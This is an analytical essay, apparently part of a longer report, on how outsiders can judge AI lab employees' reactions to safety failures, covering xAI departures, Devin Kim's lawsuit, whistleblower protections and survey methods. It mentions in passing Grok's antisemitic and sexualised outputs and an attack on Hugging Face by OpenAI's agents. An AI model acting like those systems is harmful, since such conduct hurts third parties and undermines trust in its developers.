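Deleted posts can survive as copies. TechIssuesToday published a screenshot of De Kraker's ranking "in case it gets taken down". A saved copy shows what the author was willing to publish at the time, but screenshots are easy to fake, so copies saved independently by two people are better evidence. The deletion shows only that the author, or someone with power over the author, later wanted the post gone. An engineer might delete a criticism because a manager objected, because it contained a mistake, or because hundreds of strangers were sending abuse.

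The timing of several deletions can help explain why employees removed their posts. If a dozen employees removed critical posts within an hour of a memo about social media, the memo would be by far the most likely explanation. They would have learned, at least for a while, what the company would not tolerate in public, but they might be just as blunt as before in the next launch review.

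## Resignations, dismissals and lawsuits

A resignation on its own shows only that someone left, though it can seem like stronger evidence than a post on X because the employee gives up a salary and sometimes a fortune in shares. The person may have hated how the chief executive handled a failure, or may have had a better offer, a sick parent or an idea for a new company.

To tie a departure to a leader's reaction, an outsider needs to know when the person decided to leave, what reason they gave, what else might have made them leave, and how many people leave in a normal month. In July 2025, an xAI tutor announced a resignation on Slack in the middle of the argument about Grok's praise for Hitler. The timing is about as suggestive as it could be, but nobody outside xAI knows how many tutors resigned in a normal week.

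In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and that loyalty makes them more inclined to try complaining first. He worried that the people who cared most about quality would often be the first to leave, and that the organisation would lose its best critics. A dismissal is neither exit nor voice because the employer makes the decision, but colleagues who see it may learn a good deal from it.

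### Counting exits at xAI

SpaceX announced in early February 2026 that it was buying xAI. The next week, at least eleven engineers and two co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, said they were leaving, as Ha reported. Half of xAI's twelve founders had then left, five of them within a year. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, called the scale of the exits unusual even for an industry where researchers often change employers.

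Eleven engineers announced in one week that they were leaving xAI, but it is unclear whether that is a lot for the company because neither the size of its technical staff nor its normal turnover is public. If, hypothetically, it had 500 engineers and 20% left each year, about two would leave in an average week, so eleven would be nearly six times the usual number. With 1,000 engineers and 30% yearly turnover, eleven would be about twice the usual number. The count also covers only people who announced their departures, and some may have posted that week because their colleagues had.

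In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left the Grok teams since the merger. That total combines layoffs, firings and resignations, so it doesn't show how many people chose to leave. Meta and Thinking Machines, another AI company, hired some of those who left.

Rivals' job offers are an obvious cause of departures. xAI sued OpenAI over them, accusing it of improperly encouraging xAI employees to leave. OpenAI (2025) denied this in its answer and described xAI's employees as fleeing. Each company had reason to prefer its own explanation. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*, but the ruling was about trade secrets and didn't settle why anyone had left.

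Money from the merger, which helped some of those who left start companies, was another reason to leave. xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new shares (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). The timing also points towards the merger. These engineers announced their departures in the week after the deal, but the most recent failure they could have objected to, Grok's flood of sexualised images, had started the previous year.

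The Decoder quotes Musk as saying that some exits came from a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". If he was right, xAI had pushed out some of the people whose farewells looked like resignations. But he may have had a reason to say this even if they had resigned, since a founder would usually prefer not to seem to have lost staff.

Only two of xAI's co-founders remained by mid-March, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Guodong Zhang, who oversaw xAI's image generator, was one of the latest to leave. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Zhang announced his departure on the day Musk promised to rebuild the company. Zhang may have disliked how xAI handled the scandal over the images, or Musk may have held him responsible for it. They may equally have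 fallen out over something else.

### Friendly farewells

Few people who left xAI criticised it under their own names. The table lists reasons and messages from Field, Nolan, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, and Bellan's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026).

| Person | Left | Reason or message |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin, co-founder | August 2025 | Starting a venture capital firm |
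| Devin Kim, engineer | September 2025 | Proud of the research tools his team built |
| Greg Yang, co-founder | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu, co-founder | February 2026 | Time for a "next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba, co-founder | February 2026 | Time to "recalibrate", with thanks to Musk |
| Norman Mu, safety lead | February 2026 | A "great privilege" to lead the safety team |
| Vahid Kazemi, engineer | By February 2026 | All AI labs are building the same thing, "and it's boring" |

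Kim's message is the most useful of these because there is a second account of his departure. On 3 October 2025 he posted, "September was my last month at xAI!" and praised the systems he had helped build. According to the lawsuit he filed the following June, xAI had fired him 18 days before that post for complaining about safety, and a human resources representative had escorted him out of the building. If the lawsuit is accurate, a cheerful farewell post does not show that an employee left on good terms.

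Employees who leave angry may still be polite about it because they own company shares, need a reference or hope to hire their old colleagues. A friendly farewell is therefore weak evidence that someone was happy at the company, about as weak as public praise from a current employee.

Ba promised in a post to "stay close as a friend of the team", and *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026) noted that Wu's post was positive too. Nolan describes Ba as having led research and safety at xAI, but Ba's warmth may not reflect how the safety staff felt, because Kim's lawsuit portrays Ba as the main opponent of safety work. If that portrayal is accurate, Ba would have had no grievance about neglected safety to hide, and Ba's good mood would not be evidence of how Mu felt.

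Mu's farewell listed the safety team's first risk management framework, model cards (documents that describe a model and how its makers tested it) and rounds of safety training. This is decent evidence that xAI once had a working safety team. It doesn't show whether Mu thought the team still had any influence by February, since someone who believed the company had wrecked the team might still write only about its achievements.

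DEV Community reports that the head of product safety and the person in charge of the model's personality left along with Mu. Three departures from such a small part of the company would be stronger evidence than eleven from the whole engineering staff, because money from the merger would have given engineers across the company a reason to leave. But the site misattributes other interviews, so the two departures besides Mu's need a better source.

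### Two former employees and many headlines

Other outlets copied their remarks about disillusioned staff from Field's report in The Verge. One of its two anonymous sources, who left xAI early in 2026 and feared retaliation, said Grok's sexual content was part of the reason for the disillusionment. He also said the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review beyond basic filters, and that "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The second source, who left before the February restructuring, said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship.

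The two were better placed to know about some of these things than about others. The first man's remark about disillusioned colleagues is an impression, but he could have seen for himself that xAI made many decisions about what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. He could also have known whether the safety team still existed. Field checked this against the organisation chart from xAI's published all-hands, which showed no safety team. But the chart was of four product areas, so it would probably have left out other staff, such as lawyers, too.

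The second man said that engineers put changes into production immediately and that for a long time no human reviewed them. This seems to conflict with Babuschkin's statement in February 2025 that code reviewers had missed a change to Grok's prompt. Both could be right if they meant different systems or periods.

The second man also said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Few AI company employees have said so directly what they thought their company rewarded. The remark is good evidence that he had learned this lesson, but weaker evidence that his colleagues had. He didn't connect it to any particular failure, so he may have learned it from Musk's everyday management rather than from, say, the joke about MechaHitler.

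Field doesn't quote either man on his own reasons for leaving. Both also complained that xAI was only catching up with its competitors, and an ambitious researcher could resign over that alone.

Other websites soon changed the story. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* described the two men as "several former staffers" and presented their complaints, rather than Musk's reorganisation, as the real explanation for the exits. AIChief wrote that the first man had cited "widespread disillusionment", which sounds like a finding about the workforce. DEV Community credited the interviews to TechCrunch and quoted the phrase "effectively defunct", which isn't in Field's report. Field's first source had said that infighting sometimes stalled progress, but VibeCodeHQ wrote that infighting and shifting priorities made sustained research "nearly impossible".

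None of these articles quotes a new witness on safety. Field mentions that The Washington Post had reported earlier in February on xAI's lack of attention to safety. That reporting would support the two men's account if the Post's reporters had found their own sources.

### The tutors' managers

Dismissals can also look like a response to a failure when they may have another cause. Over a weekend in September 2025, two months after Grok praised Hitler, xAI deactivated the Slack accounts of at least nine senior employees in the group that managed its AI tutors. Al-Sibai, relaying Business Insider, asked whether Musk was punishing them for Grok's behaviour or shrinking the team for some other reason, but xAI didn't explain.

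The mass layoffs in the same month make the second explanation more likely. A leader who wanted to punish those responsible for the Hitler posts would have had little reason to wait two months or to cut hundreds of tutors as well. Musk may still have blamed the managers and used a planned reduction to get rid of them.

Supervisors also called tutors in one by one and asked what they were working on and what value they added. One worker described a "sense of panic", which they connected to the meetings and not to anything leaders had said about Grok's posts. Because xAI gave no reason for removing the managers, a tutor who had criticised the company on Slack in July might still have connected the removals to Grok's posts and become more careful about what to write.

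### Devin Kim's complaint

Kim's lawsuit gives names and dates for a dismissal in the same month. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California court on 9 June. They wrote it to win the case, and Kim still has to prove its allegations. It alleges the following sequence.

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI promotes Kim, who starts reporting to Ba and complains that safety has too few resources. |
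| June 2025 | Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, begin to study Grok's political and racial bias. |
| July 2025 | Ba resists guardrails for the new Grok 4. After the Hitler posts, Kim moves to the safety team full time. |
| August 2025 | Kim sends xAI's lawyers a report on discrimination by the model, and Ba receives a copy. |
| Friday 12 September | Kim briefs Musk, who says that Ba could not name one rubric used to evaluate xAI's models. |
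| Monday 15 September | Ba tells Kim the safety project is "not working out" and fires him, in the week of a planned presentation to xAI's leaders. |

On this account, xAI's staff could have drawn opposite lessons within ten weeks from how the company treated Kim. In July Kim, who had warned about Grok, moved into safety work full time after a public failure, which suggests that the company wanted to do better. In September xAI dismissed Kim. Schein's theory would predict that the dismissal mattered more to staff than Musk's statements about safety, but the complaint contains little about what Kim's colleagues concluded. According to the complaint, most of the safety team left after Kim's dismissal, but it gives no numbers, dates or reasons. The first of The Verge's witnesses said that xAI had let the team go, which would mean that management decided on those exits.

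Ba fired Kim one working day after the briefing with Musk, which fits retaliation but doesn't prove what the retaliation was for. A manager whose boss had just questioned his competence might resent a subordinate for going over his head, whatever the briefing was about. The complaint also alleges that xAI fired Kim partly to stop his shares from vesting, or becoming his to keep. Kim may instead have been fired as part of that month's mass layoffs, though his account of a private meeting about a failing project doesn't sound like a mass layoff.

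According to the complaint, Kim put Hendrycks on the phone during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there were no grounds for firing Kim. The complaint also says Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing the reason for the firing. Hendrycks could confirm or deny the call in court, so Kim would be taking a foolish risk if he had invented it. But Hendrycks isn't a disinterested witness. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reported.

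The law also affects what goes into a complaint. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that most state whistleblower laws protect only employees who report lawbreaking. Kim's lawyers therefore link his warnings about biased answers and bioweapons to laws on discrimination, consumer protection and arms. In 2025 he may have described these problems to colleagues in similar legal terms, or he may have talked mainly about danger, and his lawyers added the statutes later.

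xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. TechCrunch asked Ba for comment, but Bellan's article contains no reply. News coverage since June has reported neither an answer from the companies nor a ruling. Until either comes, the complaint is good evidence of what Kim alleges and of which documents a court could request, including the August report, Kim's messages and any record of the Friday briefing.

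### Musk as the problem or the ally

The complaint conflicts with the usual explanation of xAI's failures. The Verge's second witness said Musk himself was undermining safety, but Kim's lawyers say Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored those instructions. They allege that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required in the European Union, and that Musk had to intervene.

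Kim is suing Musk's companies and has no obvious reason to flatter Musk, which makes this part of the complaint somewhat more credible. But Kim may hope that Musk will settle, and filed the lawsuit days before SpaceX sold shares to the public, when the company had good reason to want disputes resolved quickly. Ba had also left xAI by then, so he was easier to blame than Musk, who was still in charge.

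The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because "safety" covers different things. Musk could have wanted tests for bioweapons and legal compliance while also wanting a chatbot that said outrageous things. The complaint says that Musk's stated goal was for xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke", and it attributes the Hitler posts to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias. Even in the account more favorable to Musk, his preferences seem to have contributed to the failure.

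According to the complaint, Kim sent Musk a respectful message late on the evening of 15 September asking for his job back, and Musk did not reply. Musk may have agreed with the dismissal, left it to Ba or never read the message. The complaint does not specify whether anyone on the safety team heard about this. For anyone who did, the reason may not have mattered much, because the person who took safety complaints to Musk was gone and Ba was still there.

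### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon gave a much clearer reason for resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of acting irresponsibly (Huamani, 2026). His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). That concern is about what the companies are building, and Coxon could have held it even if he thought Anthropic's leaders had handled every past failure well.

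Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon also gave up his equity, leaving two months before any of his shares would have vested. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited until November and had both the money and the audience, so the date is fairly strong evidence that he meant what he said. Neither the date nor the 115 million views of his post, which came mostly from people who have never worked at Anthropic, shows how many colleagues agreed with him. Lichtenberg points out that employees who left earlier had said much the same to smaller audiences.

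Vesting dates also make later departures harder to interpret. Suppose ten of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him but stayed until their vesting date. They would leave in the same weeks as people who only wanted the money, so counting exits would not distinguish the two groups.

David Robinson worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years and, on leaving, wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that the company's culture was "broken". According to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he argued that AI companies kept having failures in their safety controls and should be as careful as nuclear power plants. Someone who has watched several failures from inside can judge whether leaders changed anything between them.

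OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training on its most advanced ones until it had added safeguards. It had also delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for falling short of its safety standards. These costly decisions suggest that OpenAI's leaders don't ignore risk. But they don't address Robinson's complaint about culture, because staff can still believe that raising problems will hurt their careers even when leaders halt a launch. Robinson may also have written much of the essay before the delay. Interviews with the people who found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would help, especially if they described how their managers reacted.

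### Two explanations for one dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence, according to The Currency. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

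Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Beiermeister's objections came only weeks before her dismissal, as Sayidali and colleagues note, but objecting to products is part of a product policy executive's job, so almost any dismissal would have followed an objection. It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether others who opposed adult mode kept their jobs. The headline of Saha's article, *OpenAI Fires Policy Executive Ryan Beiermeister for Opposing ChatGPT Adult Mode*, gives only one explanation, but the article reports both.

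Sayidali and colleagues argue that the dismissal is a message to everyone still at the company, because hardly anyone could prove retaliation in such a case. This is plausible whatever the true reason for the dismissal, since employees act on what they believe happened. If OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister purely for discrimination but half the policy team thought otherwise, that half might keep quiet about the next product. But the authors campaign for stronger whistleblower laws and quote nobody at OpenAI who drew this conclusion. Some employees may have trusted the company's explanation or known more about the case than reporters did.

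### Promises not to criticise

Employees who leave an AI lab may have a financial reason to say nothing. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the terms.

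Such an agreement distorts a count of public critics more than ordinary reluctance to complain does. Suppose that 100 people leave a company, 40 of them over its handling of a safety failure. Ten of the 40 might say so publicly if they had nothing to lose, but perhaps only one would if it put most of their savings at risk. An outsider who compared the two numbers would think that discontent had fallen by 90%, when only the financial risk of expressing it had changed. The one who did speak would probably be unusually determined or rich, and so a poor guide to what the other 39 thought.

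In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". OpenAI dropped one kind of agreement, but according to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, it could still forbid former employees to sell their vested shares as of July 2025. Former employees who know this may avoid criticizing the company even if they signed nothing.

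The law does little to protect people who warn about dangers that are not yet illegal. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, protects disclosures about catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. In August 2026 Congress was considering broader protection for AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. If such a law passed, the number of public critics could double without the companies' leaders having become any worse.

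### Those who stay

People who leave and speak publicly are easy for reporters to find, but they differ from those who stay. They may have more savings, better job offers or less patience. An engineer whose visa depends on the job, or whose shares vest next year, may be just as unhappy but stay. Others stay because they like how the company is run or think they can do more good inside it.

People who leave an AI lab and people who stay can agree about the danger, as happened at Anthropic. After Coxon left, Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the risk of extinction but kept his job. Samuel Marks, who also stayed, said that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that concern generally increased with seniority, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation.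 If Marks is right about seniority, Coxon's former managers may have been more worried than he was. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have disagreed about whether working at Anthropic reduced the danger or increased it.

Departures can also change how a company behaves without anyone learning anything. Suppose a company has 500 engineers, 100 of whom would object to a risky launch. The chief executive laughs off a failure, and 60 of the 100 resign. The share of engineers who would object falls from 20% to about 9%, and the next risky launch meets much less resistance. A reporter who visited before and after might write that staff had learned to stay quiet, although every remaining engineer would be as willing to object as before. To tell the difference, the reporter would have to interview the same people both times.

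## Anonymous surveys and counts of unnamed sources

Most employees never post about their company, leak a message or resign in protest, but a survey can include them. That makes surveys the only source that could directly show how common a view is among staff.

A survey needs a defined population. "Google staff" could mean everyone at the company or only the people who build AI Overviews, and the two groups might well disagree about Liz Reid's talk. Readers also need to know how the researchers recruited respondents, what share of the people they contacted answered, and how they confirmed that respondents work at the company. The questions must also cover the leaders' reaction itself, because an xAI engineer who agrees in a survey that AI is dangerous hasn't given an opinion of Musk's joke about Grok.

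*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports on a survey sent to 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, of whom 51 (55%) replied. Because the paper discloses the response rate, readers can see that even if all 51 had agreed with one of the survey's 50 statements about what labs should do, the other 41 might all have disagreed. The researchers also chose people for their expertise, so the answers don't represent the staff of any lab.

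### When most people don't answer

Suppose a company asks all its 1,000 employees whether their leaders' reaction to a recent failure has made them less willing to raise concerns, and 120 of the 200 who answer say yes. That is 60% of respondents, though a headline would probably read "60% of staff". The true share of staff could be anywhere from 12%, if the other 800 would all have said no, to 92%, if they would all have said yes.

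If a share *r* of staff answer and a share *p* of those say yes, the share of all staff who would say yes lies between *r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). The gap is the share of staff who didn't answer. In the table, 60% of respondents say yes in every row, and only the response rate changes.

| Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 92% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
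| 80% | 48% | 68% |
| 95% | 57% | 62% |

More than 83% of staff would have to answer before this survey alone could prove that a majority agreed.

A sample of 200 is large enough to give a useful estimate if it is random. If a researcher drew 200 names at random and all 200 people answered, 120 yeses would put the true share between about 54% and 66%, with 95% confidence. But volunteers may differ from everyone else, and statisticians call the resulting error *non-response bias*. It can raise or lower the result, because angry employees may be keener to answer, while frightened ones may delete the invitation.

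The extreme cases are unlikely, and a researcher can narrow the range with assumptions. If between 20% and 70% of the 800 who didn't answer would have said yes, the true share is between 28% and 68%. It would be better to pick 50 of the 800 at random and follow up until they all answer. If 20 of the 50 say yes, the best estimate for the whole company falls to 44%, with a range of roughly 33% to 55%. However, this requires tracking who has answered, which is awkward in an anonymous survey.

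### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps AI employees who want to report concerns, runs the closest thing to a proper survey of AI lab staff. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten more. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and where employees can take them. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved the structure and questions. This approval gives some reassurance about how AIWI treats participants, but it doesn't show that they are representative of their colleagues.

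Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This protects respondents but makes the results harder to use. If 50 of the 200 respondents at the invented company skipped the question about leaders and 90 of the other 150 said yes, the headline figure would still be 60%, but the limits would widen to 9% and 94%. Answers from people who don't name their employer can't be used as evidence for or against any particular company's leaders.

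AIWI also says it won't compare or rank companies, so that nobody has a reason to make an employer look better or worse. Its report may therefore not separate xAI's tutors from Anthropic's researchers. The topics it lists don't include leaders' reactions to particular failures, although respondents might mention such reactions when answering about barriers to speaking up.

AIWI has promised to publish a report, but no results from this survey seem to have appeared yet. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results from a previous survey in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Roughly half of the respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks, and none was confident that the government would understand or act on a report. Koch also said that 55% didn't know about a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have.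 A company can score well for its written reporting channels, as Anthropic did, while some of its staff have never heard of them.

AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own network, then published an open call for responses. People a whistleblowing group can reach may be more worried than their colleagues. But over 90% of respondents didn't know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers, so most were probably not campaigners on the subject.

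Koch presented these percentages without saying how many people had answered. If ten people drawn at random all give the same answer, the share of the workforce who agree could be as low as about 74%. With a hundred people, it could be as low as about 97%. AIWI's respondents weren't a random sample, so the true share could be even lower than these limits.

Koch paraphrases one respondent as expecting that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Staff learning consists of beliefs like this about what a company punishes. But this is one person's belief, Koch didn't name the company, and nothing connects the belief to a leader's reaction to a failure.

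### Checking employment without exposing employees

AIWI promises "no metadata collection" near the top of its survey page. Further down, it says it monitors "metadata on survey completion and inconsistent navigation patterns" to catch people pretending to work at an AI lab. AIWI may mean that it doesn't collect identifying data such as IP addresses but does look at how people move through the questions. An employee with a lot of unvested shares to lose might close the page before working that out. If the most frightened employees do this, the survey will underestimate how afraid employees are.

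AIWI has good reason to worry about impostors, because lab employees are a small minority of the people who might see an open survey link. Suppose 100,000 people see one and 3,000 of them work at the six companies. If 5% of the employees respond, and one in a thousand of the others pretends to be an employee, AIWI will receive 150 genuine responses and 97 false ones, which means almost 40% of its data will be false.

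AIWI's other checks also have drawbacks. A link made for one company reveals where a respondent probably works, even if they skip the question about their employer. AIWI asks trivia that only insiders should know, but if the questions are too hard for an outsider with a good chatbot, a new employee might not be able to answer them either. It also plans to remove responses that contradict themselves, which could exclude real employees who got nervous halfway through and changed their answers.

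Readers can judge such a clean-up better if they know how much it removed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that anomalies led it to exclude 3% of respondents from its survey on how much AI adds to the value of people's work. AIWI's report could also give the percentage of respondents it excluded.

Keeping the employment check separate from the answers would also help. A university could confirm each person's work email address and issue a single-use code, without recording who received which code. AIWI would accept the code without ever seeing the address. The weakness is that the employer could see that someone had received the email.

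Employees have some reason to worry about being identified. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages and used it to work out who had access to leaked information. Koch therefore has a reason to rephrase respondents' comments, but outsiders can't examine the original words, as with 404 Media's rebuilt memes.

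### Movchan's 82%

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported on a survey by Movchan Agency, in which 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once.

Mousicos gives these figures without saying who the "AI workers" were, how many answered, or how Movchan recruited them. The phrase could cover a safety researcher at OpenAI or a programmer who adds chatbots to shopping apps. Without a response rate, readers can't calculate even very wide limits like those for the invented company.

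Movchan is a public relations agency whose work includes pitching stories about technology companies to journalists. Publishing a striking percentage is also an easy way for an agency to get into the news. The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, has confirmed that 15 publicists named in its emails to reporters were fabricated, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). The founder said the agency had bought ready-made mailboxes with names and pictures as a temporary measure after a problem with its email domain a few months earlier. But Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) cites journalists who found such pitches from 2025.

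Movchan, the agency behind the survey, invented its publicists, so readers have reason not to take its respondents on trust. None of this shows that it made up the survey.

The question's wording is a problem even if every respondent was real. It covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", but Mousicos's headline mentioned only safety. Someone who noticed an exaggerated sales figure on a slide and said nothing could count among the 82%. The reported question also sets no time limit, so a single instance from years ago might be enough.

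Such silence is common in other industries. The comparable figure was 85% among the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed. That suggests 82% isn't obviously high for an office, although the questions differ and neither group is a random sample.

When asked why they had kept quiet, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity. Many respondents therefore probably owned or expected shares, so they may have had little in common with xAI's hourly tutors.

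The result also isn't evidence about any particular company's leaders. If half of the respondents worked at a company where 98% had kept quiet and half at one where 66% had, the combined figure would still be 82%. None of the reported questions mentions a failure or a leader's response to one. An engineer may have learned to stay silent from a previous employer, or from a manager who has never met the chief executive.

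### Questionnaires that companies answer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also has a questionnaire about whistleblowing, but sends it to companies rather than their employees. In answers published in July 2025, one company said its policy protected current employees from retaliation, while another said its policy also covered contractors and self-employed workers, which matters to people who train chatbots on short contracts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But the answers describe policies, and the people who gave them may have known little about whether workers trusted those policies.

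Senior managers can be too optimistic about how comfortable staff are raising concerns. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees. Of the executives, 90% believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The survey covered businesses that use AI, so the figure may not apply to AI labs, but it is a good reason not to treat a company's answers as those of its workforce.

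The institute uses the questionnaire to supplement public information when outside reviewers grade companies for its AI Safety Index. Five of the nine companies completed it for the July 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and all of them except Alibaba received failing grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, took the increase in participation as a sign that the companies care, but they may equally have noticed the publicity the grades attract. None of the five replies measures staff opinion.

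The institute and AIWI shouldn't count as two independent sources when they agree about whistleblowing, because AIWI contributed to the research behind the institute's comparison of companies' whistleblowing systems in summer 2025.

### More than two dozen sources

In November 2026, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that "many employees" of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but they were describing what other people believed rather than answering a survey. A source who has read one heated internal discussion could honestly call forty people "many".

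Mills doesn't say how many of the sources worked at each company, and some of the people who described the debates worked at neither. It is also unclear how many of the sources held the view themselves. Some insiders among the sources thought the models' safety problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The complaint most relevant to leadership, that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, came from "multiple" employees, which could mean only three people.

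With so many sources, there was probably a serious argument about releasing these models. The article is much weaker evidence that most employees took one side. It also mentions the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it doesn't report what staff concluded from their leaders' response.

The headline of Morales (2026), *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, includes the phrase "worry spreads that executives are 'out of touch'". Showing that worry was spreading would require measuring it at least twice.

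Unnamed sources are even less useful when their company is unnamed too. TIME reported on a 2024 study by the consultancy Gladstone, in which a person at an unspecified AI lab worried about the lab's "lax approach to safety". The remark may have been accurate, but readers can't tell which lab's leaders it was about.

### Sixteen anonymous disclosures

AIWI also selected 30 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026 and classed 16 of them as related to AI safety. *Anonymous Sources* points out that this one year produced more cases than the six named ones AIWI had documented across almost a decade. But AIWI chose the 22 cases it published from more than 70 it reviewed, so the comparison depends on its choices as well as on what employees did. More reporters covering AI would also produce more anonymous disclosures, even if employees were no more worried than before.

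Each case counts once, regardless of how many people were sources for it. One of the sixteen relies on a single source, while another draws on more than 250 interviews for a book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Some of the insiders didn't work at AI companies. A story about xAI's contract with the Pentagon relied on a former Pentagon official and unnamed defence analysts, and one about government use of Grok relied on federal employees and others who knew about that use.

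The totals for each company are also unreliable. AIWI attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. If the two xAI cases without xAI insiders don't count, xAI's total falls to four.

One of those four combines the "white genocide" episode of May 2025 with the antisemitic posts of July, and includes the tutors who called Grok's behaviour "inexcusable" on Slack. These tutors also appear in Business Insider's story, so adding the two sources together would count them twice. AIWI built the collection from public sources and didn't contact the companies, so its tally adds no witnesses beyond those reporters had already found.

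The list is more useful as a guide to the reporting behind it. According to AIWI, The Washington Post's February 2026 report on xAI drew on internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The Post reported that safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the companies' AI tools could produce sexual images of children, and that xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. The Verge's two sources may have been among the Post's, but the Post also had documents, so its account does not rest on opinion alone.

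In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider about users' requests for child sexual abuse material. Thirty people would be about 2% of a tutoring team of 1,500, too few to establish what most tutors thought. But they had seen the requests at work, and thirty first-hand accounts are strong evidence that the requests existed.

### Surveys that companies run themselves

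An AI company could survey its staff much better than an outsider could, because it knows who works there, can invite everyone and can repeat the same questions every year. Google has long run an annual staff survey called Googlegeist, and some of its results have leaked. In early 2019, Bloomberg reported that 74% of respondents were confident that Pichai and his management team could lead the company effectively, down from 92% a year earlier. Between the two surveys, thousands of employees had walked out over Google's treatment of executives accused of sexual misconduct, including the payment to Andy Rubin.

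The drop of 18 percentage points is better evidence of a change in opinion than any meme, because Google asked about its leaders directly and had a figure from before the scandal. But it doesn't show what caused the change, since employees had also protested that year against a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. Leaks are also selective, because an employee has little reason to send a reporter an unchanged result.

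Comparable survey figures from before and after Bard, Gemini's pictures or AI Overviews don't seem to have leaked. Even if they did, a general question about confidence in management would also pick up opinions on pay and layoffs. Some employees may also answer more positively than they feel because they doubt that a company survey is confidential.

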